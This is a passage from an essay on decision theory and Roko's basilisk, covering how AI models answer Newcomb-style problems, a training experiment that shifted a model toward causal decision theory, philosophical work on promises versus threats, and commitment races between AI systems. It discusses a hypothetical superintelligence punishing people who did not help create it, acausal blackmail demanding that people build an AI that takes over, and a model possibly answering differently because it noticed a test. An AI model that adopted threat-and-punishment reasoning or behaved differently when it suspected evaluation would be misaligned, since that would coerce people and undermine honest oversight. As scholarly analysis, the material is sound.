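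### Whether it would follow CDT at all

The disagreement over CDT matters because a machine that follows it would ignore all these questions about tracking. The statistician Radford Neal recently defended CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem, which is to take both boxes. Neal (2026) observes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that 57 years of debate have not produced a consensus. CDT's main rival in that debate is *evidential decision theory* (EDT), which recommends choosing the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Taking only the opaque box is evidence that it contains the million, so EDT recommends doing that.

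Neal argues that Newcomb's problem can arise realistically if the predictor only has to be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, and that taking both boxes is rational in such cases. With the usual prizes, any accuracy above 50.05 per cent is enough. The donors' guesses about Roko's machine would be, at best, imperfect predictions of this sort. If Neal's reasoning extends to them, the machine should treat what the donors believed as a fixed fact about the past, even if their guesses were somewhat more accurate than chance.

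Forum users have argued about whether a superintelligence would come to reject CDT whatever its goals, because doing so would help it achieve them. One participant thought not, because an agent that starts with CDT has no reason to care about predictions that others have already made, as Soares and Fallenstein also found. His opponent replied that the machine might have learned a different theory before it became superintelligent, and would then have no reason to return to CDT. The first answered that learning about a theory does not mean adopting it. On either account, much depends on which theory the machine starts with, which for an AI system depends on its training.

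Even a machine that rejected CDT would not necessarily punish anyone. An agent following EDT takes account of everything it already knows. Once the machine knows that a donor refused, punishing her is no longer evidence that she complied, so under EDT, as under CDT, punishment has only drawbacks. To have a reason to punish, the machine must evaluate its policy as if it had not yet learned of the refusal, as UDT requires, and must also conclude that donors' decisions depended on that policy.

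### How AI models answer Newcomb's problem

Existing AI systems offer some evidence about which decision theory training tends to produce. The standard test is DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends in a particular case, and random guessing would get 40 per cent of them right. The other 130 ask what the model itself would favour. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the 407 correctly. Ignorance of the theories therefore no longer explains much about which one a leading model prefers.

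Models' answers mostly conflict with CDT. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* put Newcomb's problem to seven models current in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, and all seven took one box. The wording of the prompt can change the answer, though. Another forum user found that Fable 5 took both boxes by default, but only one when the prompt told it to ignore what philosophers think.

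Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that among the company's recent models, those with a better understanding of decision theory agree with EDT more often, and that the same model agrees with EDT more often when it spends more computation on its answer. The people who built DTBench have found the same link in other companies' models, but it is much weaker at OpenAI (a correlation of 0.55) than at Anthropic (0.97), and they do not know why. The link might reflect better reasoning, or it might reflect training on text by people who dislike CDT, including a good deal from LessWrong.

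Some of the questions also measure other things. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes one in which an AI assistant notices that a programmer's new agent will end up behaving more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and asks whether the assistant must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as agreement with CDT on the benchmark. But someone who favours EDT could also think that the assistant doesn't have to warn her.

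Training can also push a model towards CDT. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning might do this, because many of its methods select actions that cause high reward. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin* tested the idea by having Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, play prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. A player who cooperates loses one point and gives the copy two. The researchers ran the model 16 times on each question and graded each run by its average score against the other 15.

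If eight runs cooperate and eight defect, the cooperators score about −0.07 on average and the defectors about 1.07. The training strengthens whatever did better than the group's average, so it strengthens defection, even though a group averages 1 when everyone cooperates and 0 when everyone defects. After 70 rounds of training, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way.

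The researchers designed this set-up to produce the effect easily. They think a company is very unlikely to train a commercial model on such games, and other training might easily undo the change. But the experiment shows that a model's stated decision theory can shift as a side effect of training with no mention of decision theory. A donor who expects every advanced machine to converge on the same theory has to explain why such shifts would stop as machines become more capable.

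The preference for EDT may also be misleading, because EDT and functional decision theory (FDT) give the same answer to most of DTBench's attitude questions. When the researchers who trained Kimi asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. Anthropic looked at 102 of Mythos 5's answers in which the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, Mythos 5 concluded that FDT and EDT gave the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT gave the same answer as CDT and a different one from EDT, and it chose FDT's answer ten times.

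In one of those 12 cases, an accurate predictor sends a letter asking for $100 million. It sends the letter only if either there is no scandal and the recipient will pay, or there is a scandal, costing $150 million, and the recipient will not pay. Paying would be good evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends it. But paying does not prevent a scandal, and a recipient with a policy of refusing gets the letter only when there is one anyway. Mythos 5 refused to pay. It also recognised the problem, named the source paper and noted the paper's expected answer. Anthropic allows that the model may have been responding partly to signs that this was a test.

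Mythos 5 was the target in that case, and under CDT it lost nothing by refusing. In all 102 answers, CDT or EDT also recommended the option that the model attributed to FDT. Once a target has refused, CDT and EDT both recommend against punishing it, so a threatener that carried out the threat would have to accept the loss on the basis of FDT alone.

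## Why keeping promises need not mean carrying out threats

Theories that let an agent accept a loss for the sake of a policy are appealing largely because they make its promises credible. An agent that follows one can be trusted to repay help after it has stopped needing it. Punishing a refusal puts the agent in much the same position, because the other party has already acted and following through can only leave the agent worse off. A donor who expects Roko's machine to keep its promises might therefore expect it to carry out its threats too. According to the LessWrong wiki's page *Roko's basilisk*, an agent that can precommit to a promise it would lose by keeping can also precommit to a threat it would lose by carrying out. But such an agent may still have reason to keep promises without carrying out threats.

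### Paying for success and paying for failure

A promise costs its maker something when it succeeds, and a threat when it fails. An invented example shows how much this matters. Someone's help is worth 10 to an agent, and returning the help would cost the agent 4. Let *a*₁ be the chance that the other party helps an agent who keeps promises, and *a*₀ the chance that it helps one who breaks them. The promise-keeper expects 6*a*₁ and the promise-breaker expects 10*a*₀, so keeping the promise pays only if

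6 × *a*₁ > 10 × *a*₀.

In the running example, carrying out the threat is worthwhile if 20 × (*a*₁ − *a*₀) is greater than 1 − *a*₁. The threatener loses less as the threat becomes more effective, and nothing when it always works, whereas the promiser loses more as the promise succeeds more often, because every helper has to be rewarded.

| *a*₁ | *a*₀ | Keeping the promise | Breaking it | Carrying out the threat | Bluffing |
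|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 17.9 | 12.0 |

In the last row, the other party predicts too poorly for keeping the promise to be worthwhile, but the threat is still worth carrying out. If the other party predicts correctly with probability *r* and acts on the prediction, keeping the promise is worthwhile when *r* is above 0.625, whereas carrying out the threat is worthwhile above about 0.512. Most of this gap, but not all of it, arises because the threatener loses little by punishing. If the threatener also stood to gain 10, and lost 4 by punishing, *r* would have to be above about 0.583. So the difference in losses does not by itself make promises easier to sustain than threats.

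People have a reason to become good judges of promises, and to make that known, which they lack in the case of threats. Suppose that a helper loses 4 by helping an agent and gains 10 if the agent keeps its promise to help in return. If she cannot tell promise-keepers from promise-breakers, the agent does best to break its promise, so she does best to give no help and ends with 0. If she can tell them apart perfectly, the agent does best to keep its promise, and she ends with 6. By contrast, a target who learns to tell real threats from bluffs only gives the threatener a reason to make the threat real.

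### Two farmers

In 1984 Gauthier defended carrying out failed threats. Ten years later he tried to find a principle that would support keeping promises without supporting most threats. He begins with a farmer whose crops will be ready next week and a neighbour whose crops will be ready the week after. Both would do better harvesting together than working alone. But once the farmer's crops are in, he will sell up and retire to Florida, where nobody from the district will trouble him. He has no particular feelings about his neighbour. She will help only if she expects help in return, and she is a good judge of sincerity and he is a poor liar.

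The farmer's life will go better if he can sincerely assure her that he will return her help, even though he will then have to do it. To be sincere, he must intend to help her and believe that he will. He cannot believe this if he thinks he will later have sufficient reason to leave for Florida and will act on it. So when he gives the assurance, he must accept that he will have stronger reasons to honour it than to save himself the work.

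Gauthier considers two ways of avoiding this conclusion. The farmer might give most weight to the whole plan now and most weight to his own convenience later. But because he can foresee this change, his present assurance is insincere. Or he might talk himself into the useful but false belief that returning the help is rational. Gauthier replies that there is no need to call the belief false. He judges a way of deliberating by how well a person's life goes when she uses it, counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it leads to. The farmer gets his harvest in by deliberating in a way that lets him give sincere assurances, so that way of deliberating is rational, and so is the help he then gives.

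Gauthier's test for whether a person should honour an assurance is whether doing so leaves them better off than if they had given no assurance at all. Someone who promises to meet a colleague tomorrow, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, may break the promise because it fails this test. If he offers $100 for something that is worth that much to him, and then realises that the seller would have taken $50, he should still pay, because the offer passes the test even though a lower one would have been better.

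### The lane

In Gauthier's next story, the two farms share a lane to the public road, and the neighbour decides to stop helping to maintain it. She expects the farmer to maintain it alone because he needs it. He threatens to let it fall into disrepair if she stops. She would rather do her share than lose the lane, so the threat will work if she believes it.

If she stops anyway, the farmer can maintain the lane alone, as he would have done without the threat, or he can carry out the threat and lose the lane. Carrying it out leaves him worse off than if he had never made it. By the test for assurances, nearly all threats are foolish. A rational person cannot sincerely intend to do what he knows he will have no good reason to do, so the farmer cannot sincerely make the threat. The test gives the same results for the numerical examples. An agent that returns help it has received ends with 6,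 compared with 0 if it had promised nothing, while a threatener that punishes a refusal ends with −1, compared with 0 if it had made no threat.

Gauthier gave up his earlier view because a threatener whose threat fails learns, before he has to carry it out, that making it did not improve his life. This is true even if the gamble was reasonable. The farmer who receives help, by contrast, got what he wanted by giving his assurance.

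The new principle also rules out some promises. Gauthier describes a case in which mutual help will be worth 8 to an agent with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, while going without help is worth 5. Mutual help is therefore worth 6.4 on average, so promising to return the help looks worthwhile. The other party gets 10 if the agent returns her help, 0 if it does not, and 9 if she stays out of the arrangement. If the agent promises to repay her only when it is lucky, she can expect 8 on average, which is less than 9, so she will help only if it promises to repay her in either case. But if the agent is unlucky, repaying her leaves it with 0 instead of 5. It would therefore break the promise and, knowing this, cannot sincerely make it.

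To recover some of these opportunities, Gauthier turns to policies. A firm may have a policy of retaliating against competitors who cut their prices. A single act of retaliation may lose money, even counting its effect on the firm's reputation, but the policy as a whole may still leave the firm better off than having none. In that case, Gauthier thinks the firm should retaliate. He makes an exception for what he calls an apocalyptic threat, which would bring utter disaster on whoever carried it out. No benefits from the rest of the policy could make up for that, so a rational agent would not carry out the threat and cannot sincerely make it, even if it would almost certainly work.

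The exception covers nuclear retaliation but offers little protection from a superintelligence that loses little by punishing people. The appeal to policies also has a more general weakness. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, reports that Gauthier later abandoned this appeal because of an objection from the philosopher Joe Mintoff. If the first threat fails, the policy has brought no benefits yet and may never bring any, so the agent has no reason to keep to it. A rational agent would foresee this and not adopt the policy.

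Roko's machine would be in that position with every donor, because it could not count earlier gifts among the benefits of its policy. The same reasoning applies to rewards. The farmer owes his neighbour help because he gave her an assurance, but the machine gave the donors none. Gauthier's principle distinguishes promises from threats only for agents who existed at the time to make them.

### Where the line falls

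MacIntosh (2013) argues in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* that Gauthier cannot separate keeping promises from carrying out threats. One of his objections resembles Vorobej's point about deterrent dispositions, but applies to promises as well. Once the neighbour has helped, the farmer's best intention is to leave for Florida, and the neighbour can foresee that he will change his mind. Gauthier suggested in correspondence that a person whose commitments lapsed in this way would not have the most useful style of deliberation. MacIntosh agreed, but thought the problem would return as long as the person's aims stayed the same. If he is right, the problem affects promises as much as threats, which gives nobody a reason to expect that a promise-keeper will punish.

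Another objection is that the farmer knowingly gives up an easier week when he returns the help, just as a threatener knowingly gives something up by punishing. Gauthier can answer that the farmer is still better off than if he had promised nothing. MacIntosh calls this a consolation and points out that someone who declines to make threats loses something too, namely an excellent chance of preventing an attack. In his view, Gauthier's new agent chooses intentions to avoid the worst possible outcome, while the old one chose them by expected value. MacIntosh finds it hard to say which is more intuitive, and tries to settle the matter by showing that the new theory contradicts itself.

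MacIntosh imagines that the agent can arrange to be brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. This would make an attack less likely, so Gauthier's theory recommends it. But it would also produce an intention to retaliate, which the theory condemns, so MacIntosh concludes that the theory also forbids it. This argument is not very convincing, because by his own description the new desires would make retaliation worthwhile for the agent, and Gauthier's theory does not condemn an intention to do something worthwhile. Even if it did, a theory can treat an intention as irrational without forbidding every act that would produce it. Parfit, for example, thought it could be rational to make oneself irrational.

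MacIntosh's own solution is the change of preferences he had already proposed for deterrence. He thinks a fully rational agent's preferences would change automatically whenever the change served its existing aims, much as beliefs change with the evidence. The agent would then keep its promises as well as carry out its threats. But on his account it would want to retaliate only against attackers whom the threat had made less likely to attack. If it learned that its enemy could never have been influenced, it would have no reason to retaliate. So even under the theory that links promises and threats most closely, the agent would spare a target whose behavior did not depend on its policy.

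He is more convincing when he observes that some promises have the structure of threats. An agent might have to guarantee its cooperation in return for an 80 per cent chance of someone else's. If it is unlucky, it must cooperate with a person who has not cooperated with it. Finkelstein develops this point with an example of two farmers, Clarence and Doreen. Clarence's field is twice the size of Doreen's, so she will not simply exchange a week's ploughing with him. She offers a coin toss instead. He must plough her field either way, and she will plough his if he wins. Clarence accepts and loses. Finkelstein thinks that if he should keep an ordinary promise, he should keep this one, because he received the even chance of help he bargained for.

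A threatener whose threat has failed can make the same argument, since it wanted a better chance of compliance and got one. Finkelstein concludes that the important difference is between sure gains and risky ones, and that a promise can bring either. She proposes that carrying out a failed threat is rational if the improvement in the chances was worth more than the full cost of carrying it out. In her example, Abigail wants to keep Burt from applying for a job and threatens to tell his wife about his affair. His staying out is worth $1,000 to her, and the threat lowers the chance that he will apply from 80 to 60 per cent, so it is worth $200. Telling his wife would cost Abigail $300. When she makes the threat, the expected cost is only $180, because there is a 40 per cent chance that she will not have to carry it out, so the threat looks worthwhile. But if Burt applies, carrying it out would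 cost the full $300, which is more than the threat was worth, so by Finkelstein's test she should not tell his wife.

The test restrains threateners who would lose a lot by punishing, but it barely restrains the one in the running example. If the target would never comply without a threat, the threatener passes Finkelstein's test when the chance of compliance is above 5 per cent, which is only slightly higher than the threshold of about 4.8 per cent when it judges the policy in advance.

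The argument depends largely on whether a chance that came to nothing was a benefit. Finkelstein cites American courts that have awarded damages to patients for a lost chance of recovery, which suggests that a chance can be worth something in itself. Someone who thinks a losing lottery ticket is worth nothing can still hold Gauthier's position. He would help the neighbour who had helped him, but he would not plough Doreen's field after losing the toss or punish anyone. He would miss some profitable gambles, but his behaviour would be consistent. Keeping ordinary promises therefore does not commit an agent to carrying out threats, although keeping promises that have already turned out badly comes close to committing him to it.

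Agents that follow updateless decision theory keep the risky promises, because bad luck does not change which policy was best in advance. If they repay help but do not punish refusals, the reason must be how other agents respond to the two policies, not Gauthier's test.

### Trading without giving in

According to the LessWrong wiki, some decision theories can follow through on acausal threats and promises, but "this doesn't imply that such theories can be blackmailed". Blackmail also depends on how the target responds, and an agent that would carry out its own threats need not give in to those of others. An agent could be willing to give something in return for a past benefit but not to avoid a punishment. If enough targets were like this, promises would bring help to an agent choosing its policy in advance, while threats would only use up its resources on punishment. Gauthier similarly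 concludes by suggesting that threats might never be rational in a world of fully rational people, because the best response to a threatener may be a policy of resistance. Nobody has a comparable reason to resist a fair exchange.

This picture is plausible, but no one has proved it. According to the wiki, nobody has formally shown that agents using any theory of this kind would give in to blackmail, or when they would, and nobody has defined a blackmail-free equilibrium. In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky called it "obvious" that there was an equilibrium in which agents accept every beneficial acausal trade and ignore all acausal blackmail, but he added that a formal proof would have to wait for a better version of his theory. Even if such an equilibrium exists, agents may not reach it. In the program games, a threatener that punishes refusals and a target that complies were also in equilibrium.

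The wiki adds that if updateless decision theory were open to blackmail, that would suggest it was not the best theory. This may be a reasonable standard, but it makes the claim that the best theory resists blackmail hard to test. Any theory found to be open to blackmail would no longer count as the best, and a donor would learn nothing about which theory a real machine will follow.

### What would have happened otherwise

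An agent that intends to accept trades and ignore threats also has to tell them apart. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a LessWrong post, starts from the natural idea of a default, which is what would have happened if the other agent had left you alone. Blackmail offers you two options that are both worse than the default, while trade offers you something better. Without a default, refraining from blowing up your car would count as giving you a benefit.

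The problem is that by the time the demand arrives, the default has already failed to happen. Your choices and their payoffs may be the same in both cases. The post tentatively concludes that "blackmail" may be only a name for the feeling that you should not cooperate. If so, the rule against giving in to blackmail relies on intuition to identify what counts as blackmail.

A commenter proposed a more exact default: what the other agent would do if it thought you could not respond to incentives. Suppose a man will save a drowning child only if you pay him $1,000. He is blackmailing you if he would have saved the child anyway when he thought you could not be persuaded to pay. A machine that cares only about paperclips would have let the child drown, so the same demand from the machine is an offer of trade. The commenter noted that this definition gives agents an incentive to make themselves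 crueller, so that their threats will look like offers. Another user objected that an agent incapable of responding to incentives is not well defined.

Defining a threat as something the threatener would be worse off carrying out has a similar problem. One user described a man who enjoys blowing up cars and demands $10,000 to leave yours alone. Since he would enjoy blowing up your car, he is only giving you a warning by Schelling's definition, but most people would call it extortion.

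The same uncertainty applies to a version of Roko's machine that gives a wonderful life to everyone who donated and nothing to anyone else. If the machine is benevolent and would otherwise have helped everybody, it is punishing those who gave nothing, which somewhat sets back its own goals. If it has no interest in human welfare and would otherwise have helped nobody, it is rewarding its donors. Non-donors are treated the same in both cases, and they can tell whether they faced a threat only by knowing what the machine would have done if donations had not mattered to it.

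Even refusing a bad bargain can count as a threat. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who announces that she will refuse anything below $5 is saying that, if he offers her $4, she will give up $4 to cost him $6. Her policy is to harm someone who does not comply, even at her own expense. A proposer who could not respond to incentives would offer $4 regardless, and she would do better to take it, so her announcement is a threat by the commenter's standard too. Similarly, in the running example, if the threatener is certain to punish, a target that refuses ends up 90 worse off than if it had complied, and leaves the threatener 21 worse off.

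Yudkowsky does not see insisting on an equal share as a threat. He regards $5 as fair and would resist a demand for $6 by accepting it only some of the time. On this approach, a condition is not a threat if it leaves the other side with a fair share. That fits most people's sense of the ultimatum game, but it requires the players to agree on what is fair before they can agree on who is threatening whom. When firefighters go on strike, the union and the city may each accuse the other of endangering the public. If both have a rule of never giving in to threats, but they disagree about what each owed the other to begin with, both will have to hold out to follow their rule.

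## When the target commits to refuse

A target with a *refusal policy* never complies with threats, however much worse off that leaves it on a given occasion. The union and the city disagree about who is threatening whom, but there is no such dispute in the running example, so the target at least knows when to apply its policy.

### A refusal the threatener knows about

A threatener that knows the target will refuse makes no threat, since it would lose 1 by punishing and gain nothing. The target ends with 0 instead of the −10 it would get if it were known to comply, and it never suffers the punishment it was willing to risk. Parfit argued in 1984 that if people could all see each other's dispositions, each would probably do best to become trustworthy and to ignore threats.

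The policy is still risky, because some threateners may punish a target they know will refuse. Let *t* be the chance that a target known to comply receives a threat, and *u* the chance that a target known to refuse suffers the punishment. The target loses 10*t* on average by complying and 100*u* by refusing, so refusing is better when *u* is less than a tenth of *t*. If a target known to comply would certainly receive a threat, refusing is better as long as fewer than one threatener in ten punishes refusers anyway.

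Such threateners need not be stupid or cruel. They may have bound themselves when they expected most targets to give in, and then met one that didn't. Nobody can exploit a target that never gives in, since nobody gains from harming it, but a threatener that is already bound may still harm it.

### A commitment to ignore the refusal

In the 1984 version of Parfit's story about the bomb and the coconut, I become someone who ignores threats. Parfit remarks that you were foolish not to have threatened in advance to ignore this change in me. If you had, my new disposition would have led to both our deaths.

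The forum discussion of the mayor and the crime boss started from the same difficulty. In their town, nobody can break a hypnotic suggestion. A newly elected mayor with many secrets broadcasts a session in which a hypnotist makes her unable to give in to blackmail, and the blackmailers lose interest. Every new mayor then does the same on the first day in office. But on the night of the next election, the boss sends the winner a video of his own session, in which the hypnotist makes him blackmail her even if she has been hypnotized to refuse. She would lose 100 if she went ahead with her session and 10 if she canceled it and gave in, so she cancels it.

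| Who binds himself or herself | Boss | Mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mayor, and the boss finds out in time | 0 | 0 |
| Only the boss, and the mayor finds out in time | +20 | −10 |
| Both, before either finds out about the other | −1 | −100 |

Binding oneself is riskier for the mayor than for the boss. With the payoffs of the running example, the boss needs only a chance above 1/21 that the mayor will see his video before her session. Suppose he will bind himself unless he learns that she has already done so. She loses 100 if her broadcast reaches him too late and 10 if she never binds herself, so her session is worthwhile only if the chance of reaching him in time is above 9/10. The boss can take a bigger gamble because he loses so little by punishing her. If he lost 100, he would need a chance above 5/6.

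### The baron and the countess

*The Blackmail Equation*, a 2010 post by Stuart Armstrong, describes a model of blackmail that he credits to Yudkowsky. A baron and a countess have had an affair. If it becomes public, each loses 100. The baron wants the countess to pay him 10 to keep quiet. He has four tactics, each of which fixes what he will do if she pays and if she doesn't. He evaluates each tactic by assuming she already knows he has chosen it.

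| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she does not | Her best reply | Baron | Countess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Keep quiet | Not pay | 0 | 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Not pay | −100 | −100 |
| Not a word | Keep quiet | Keep quiet | Not pay | 0 | 0 |
| Blackmail | Keep quiet | Reveal | Pay | +10 | −10 |

Blackmail earns the baron the most, so he chooses it and his target pays. Carrying out the threat would lose him ten times what he gains if it succeeds, but this doesn't matter, because she pays and he never has to carry it out. Armstrong adds that the baron could just as well threaten to burn down his own palace and sell his children into slavery.

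The result depends on an advantage that the model gives the baron. His tactics can respond to what the countess does, while she can only pay or not pay, and both know that she treats his tactic as fixed. Armstrong calls this a "superior epistemic vantage", and notes that two agents cannot each have it over the other. If the countess had it, she could choose "refuse, whatever his tactic is". The baron would then lose 100 by revealing the affair and nothing by keeping quiet, so he would keep quiet.

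A third party could have the advantage over the baron. The countess's brother, an archduke, might announce that he will shoot the baron if the baron blackmails her or reveals the affair. If the baron has to take that as given, he says nothing. However, the model leaves out how anyone gets the advantage. Armstrong concedes that his two programs for the baron and the countess would do badly against agents in general and might run forever.

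### What "first" means

A reader asked why the countess couldn't have precommitted never to respond to blackmail. Another answered that whoever precommits first wins. If the baron has already bound himself, it is too late for her. If she had publicly bound herself first, he would not have made the threat, so we can infer from his threat that she hadn't.

Another commenter under *The Blackmail Equation* argued that no agent precommits first, because an agent's program already determines what it will do in every situation, including how it will react to other agents' commitments. On this view, an agent that "makes" a precommitment has only discovered something about its own program, and can at most tell others about it.

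The obvious objection is that people change. One participant said he might consider a drastic policy at ten o'clock and lose his nerve if the situation arose five minutes later, but be ready to act on it by eleven because he had made up his mind in between. The other commenter could accept this, since what the first was like at ten also determined that he would make up his mind. They ended up fairly close, agreeing that timing matters for a narrow resolution, such as never paying this particular baron, but not for a general policy that already covers whatever the agent may learn.

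If so, being first depends more on what an agent knows when it commits than on the date. *The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 post by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses "first" in this sense. Two agents learn about each other, each on its own timeline, while deciding what to commit to. The first is the one that settles its policy before taking account of the other's.

This helps when one agent has actually made a commitment and the other learns of it, but not when each side only acts *as if* it had made one. The threatener can act as if it had committed to punish even targets committed to refusing, and the target can act as if it had committed to refuse even those threateners. Each can keep adding clauses to counter the other's. One reader suggested that the countess should follow the commitment she would have wanted, up to the highest level of such reasoning she can model, but the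 baron can do this too. If neither gives way, the threatener in the running example ends with −1 and the target with −100. Since neither made an actual commitment, there is no date or document to show which of them should have yielded.

Roko's donors decide before the machine exists. The machine can see itself as first only by reasoning from a standpoint where its own policy is settled and theirs is still open. A donor can equally well imagine a standpoint where her refusal is settled and the machine's policy is open. Neither standpoint is more real than the other, since nobody ever occupied either.

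If both parties exist at the same time, they could agree on a way to establish which of them committed first. One forum proposal is for them to register commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain. A commitment would become final only after a delay, and whoever registered second could make their final decision depend on what the first party decided. If two drivers had both sworn not to swerve, the one who registered second would then have time to back down. But this requires a common clock and a system that both sides use, which are not available to a machine and people who died before it existed.

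### Commitment races

Kokotajlo thinks that "consequentialists" are prone to *commitment races*, in which each party gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. He uses the word narrowly, for agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their options and don't care how those options arose, for instance whether someone created them out of malice.

1. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate.
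2. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless it fears for its reputation, because giving in has better consequences than being punished.
3. When two such agents meet, the one that has already settled its commitments can therefore dictate to the one that has not.
4. Learning about the other agent is risky, because an agent that discovers a commitment will adapt to it.
5. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, although it would choose its commitments better if it thought for longer.
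6. If both commit without knowing about each other, their commitments may clash, and neither can then back down.

He compares the first and second steps to the behavior of bullies and cowards, with the same agent acting as one or the other depending on whether it is ahead or behind.

The clash in the last step can happen without bad intentions. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but define it by different standards of fair division. The first counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as bullying, and the second uses the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose they have to divide 100 units, and the second system can use at most 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two shares, which gives each system 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets about 67 and the second about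 33. If the first system insists on 67 and the second on 50, their demands exceed the total by 17 units, each sees the other as a bully, and they end up at war.

One of several objections to the argument is that a commitment works only on someone who observes it. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws away his steering wheel gains nothing if his opponent has put on a blindfold. But he may still be able to see her, and by putting on the blindfold she commits herself to ignoring whatever he does.

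Another suggestion is to commit conditionally, with exceptions for anything one might later regret. While deciding which exceptions to include, the agent may realise that a certain kind of threatener will threaten it whatever it commits to. If it then makes an exception for that kind, it has given in.

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo argues that this may not hold for AI systems. He says people are bad at making lifelong commitments, whereas an AI system could make one by changing its code. It might also be better at proving that it had done so, harder to retaliate against and less worried about its reputation. He does not claim that disaster is likely, and he says he is not certain that the problem is big.

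### Would sensible agents race?

Yudkowsky answers that commitment races occur only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet somebody who seems committed. If somebody demands $6 from him in the ultimatum game, he accepts with a probability just low enough that she earns less than the fair $5 on average. His response doesn't depend on when she committed, so she gains nothing by committing earlier.

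Kokotajlo largely accepted this for truly rational agents, but he was less confident that the AI systems people build will be like that. Experts asked for a theory of rational choice today would probably offer CDT or standard game theory, and both recommend adapting to a commitment the other side has already made. A system might start out with such a theory, or learn it from people, and enter a commitment race before it could adopt a better one.

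Wei Dai doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he did not know how to turn what Yudkowsky would do in one particular game into a general decision theory. He thought it just as plausible that clever agents would keep trying to win the races. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a basic structural issue he did not know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have.

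Another critic asked whether Yudkowsky's approach removes the incentive to race or just moves it. His policy gives other people a reason to accept his idea of a fair share, but they could give him a reason to accept theirs by adopting a policy of punishing him in proportion to how far his idea differs from theirs. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently intelligent agents would not play in a way that rewards anyone for being one step more sophisticated, and would refuse to deal with those who tried. The critic pointed out that both sides lose something when one refuses, and asked why most superintelligences should share this attitude.

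Kokotajlo draws fairly optimistic conclusions from human experience, because people have evolved and learned many defences against exploitation, and bullying becomes less rewarding as more potential victims resist. He observes that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping remains rare where governments suppress it. Dai is more pessimistic, because people give in to empty threats and governments negotiate with terrorists quite often. He adds that an acausal threatener could demand much more than a kidnapper, by requiring its victims to build an AI system that shares its goals and then let that system take over.

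That is close to the demand Roko's readers imagined. The threatener in his scenario did not exist yet, so no police force could suppress it, but it also could not kidnap anyone first and negotiate afterwards.

### Deciding before learning more

A policy-selecting agent may not be safe from these races, even though it can wait until a situation arises and then do what it would have committed to. It still has to decide how much to learn before choosing its policy, and one researcher who had tried to formalise updatelessness argued in 2024 that every choice has drawbacks.

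Learning about the other side helps an agent avoid a fight, but it can also let the other side exploit the agent. In the game of chicken, a driver who swerves only if she sees her opponent driving straight will never crash, but an opponent who knows this will drive straight. A driver who ignores what her opponent does can't be manipulated this way, but she may crash. Merely thinking about the opponent's incentives can be learning too much, since it may reveal what he is going to do.

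The running example shows how two careful agents can end up in conflict. Suppose the threatener thinks there is an even chance that the target will give in to a settled threat. It then expects to gain 9.5 from a policy of punishing refusals, so it adopts that policy. The target thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that any threatener will leave a settled refuser alone. It expects to lose 5 by refusing and 10 by complying, so it settles on refusing. Each has chosen the best policy given its beliefs, but the threatener ends with −1 and the target with −100. Selecting policies did not protect them, because each choice depended on the agent's beliefs about the other.

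The researcher argues that the other side could still influence an agent that learned everything first and then decided which information to use, because that decision would depend on everything the agent had learned. If the decision did not depend on what the agent had learned, the agent might as well not have learned it. He thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily, though he bases this on judgement rather than calculation. He allows that some kinds of information may turn out to be safe for almost everyone to have.

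*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a partial remedy for agents that commit themselves before they have thought of some relevant possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its original beliefs to include that possibility and reconsiders which policy would have been best. This could free a target from a foolish refusal policy, but a threatener could also exploit it by getting the target to consider a possibility under which giving in looks better.

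A forum post from April 2025 argued that a superintelligence could easily solve the whole problem. According to the post, an agent need not hurry, because it can think for as long as it likes provided that it does not simulate the other side until it has finished. It should then commit never to give in to threats, and to retaliate with half as much harm as it suffers. When dividing a resource, it should choose a demand near the fair share and a limited penalty for an opponent that demands too much.

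In the post's example, two agents each demand 51 per cent of a pie. Under its rule, each agent reduces the other's share to 49 per cent, then destroys a further half a point of it for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each penalty triggers another, smaller one, until both agents end with 47 per cent. Their small disagreement destroys 6 per cent of the pie but does not escalate further.

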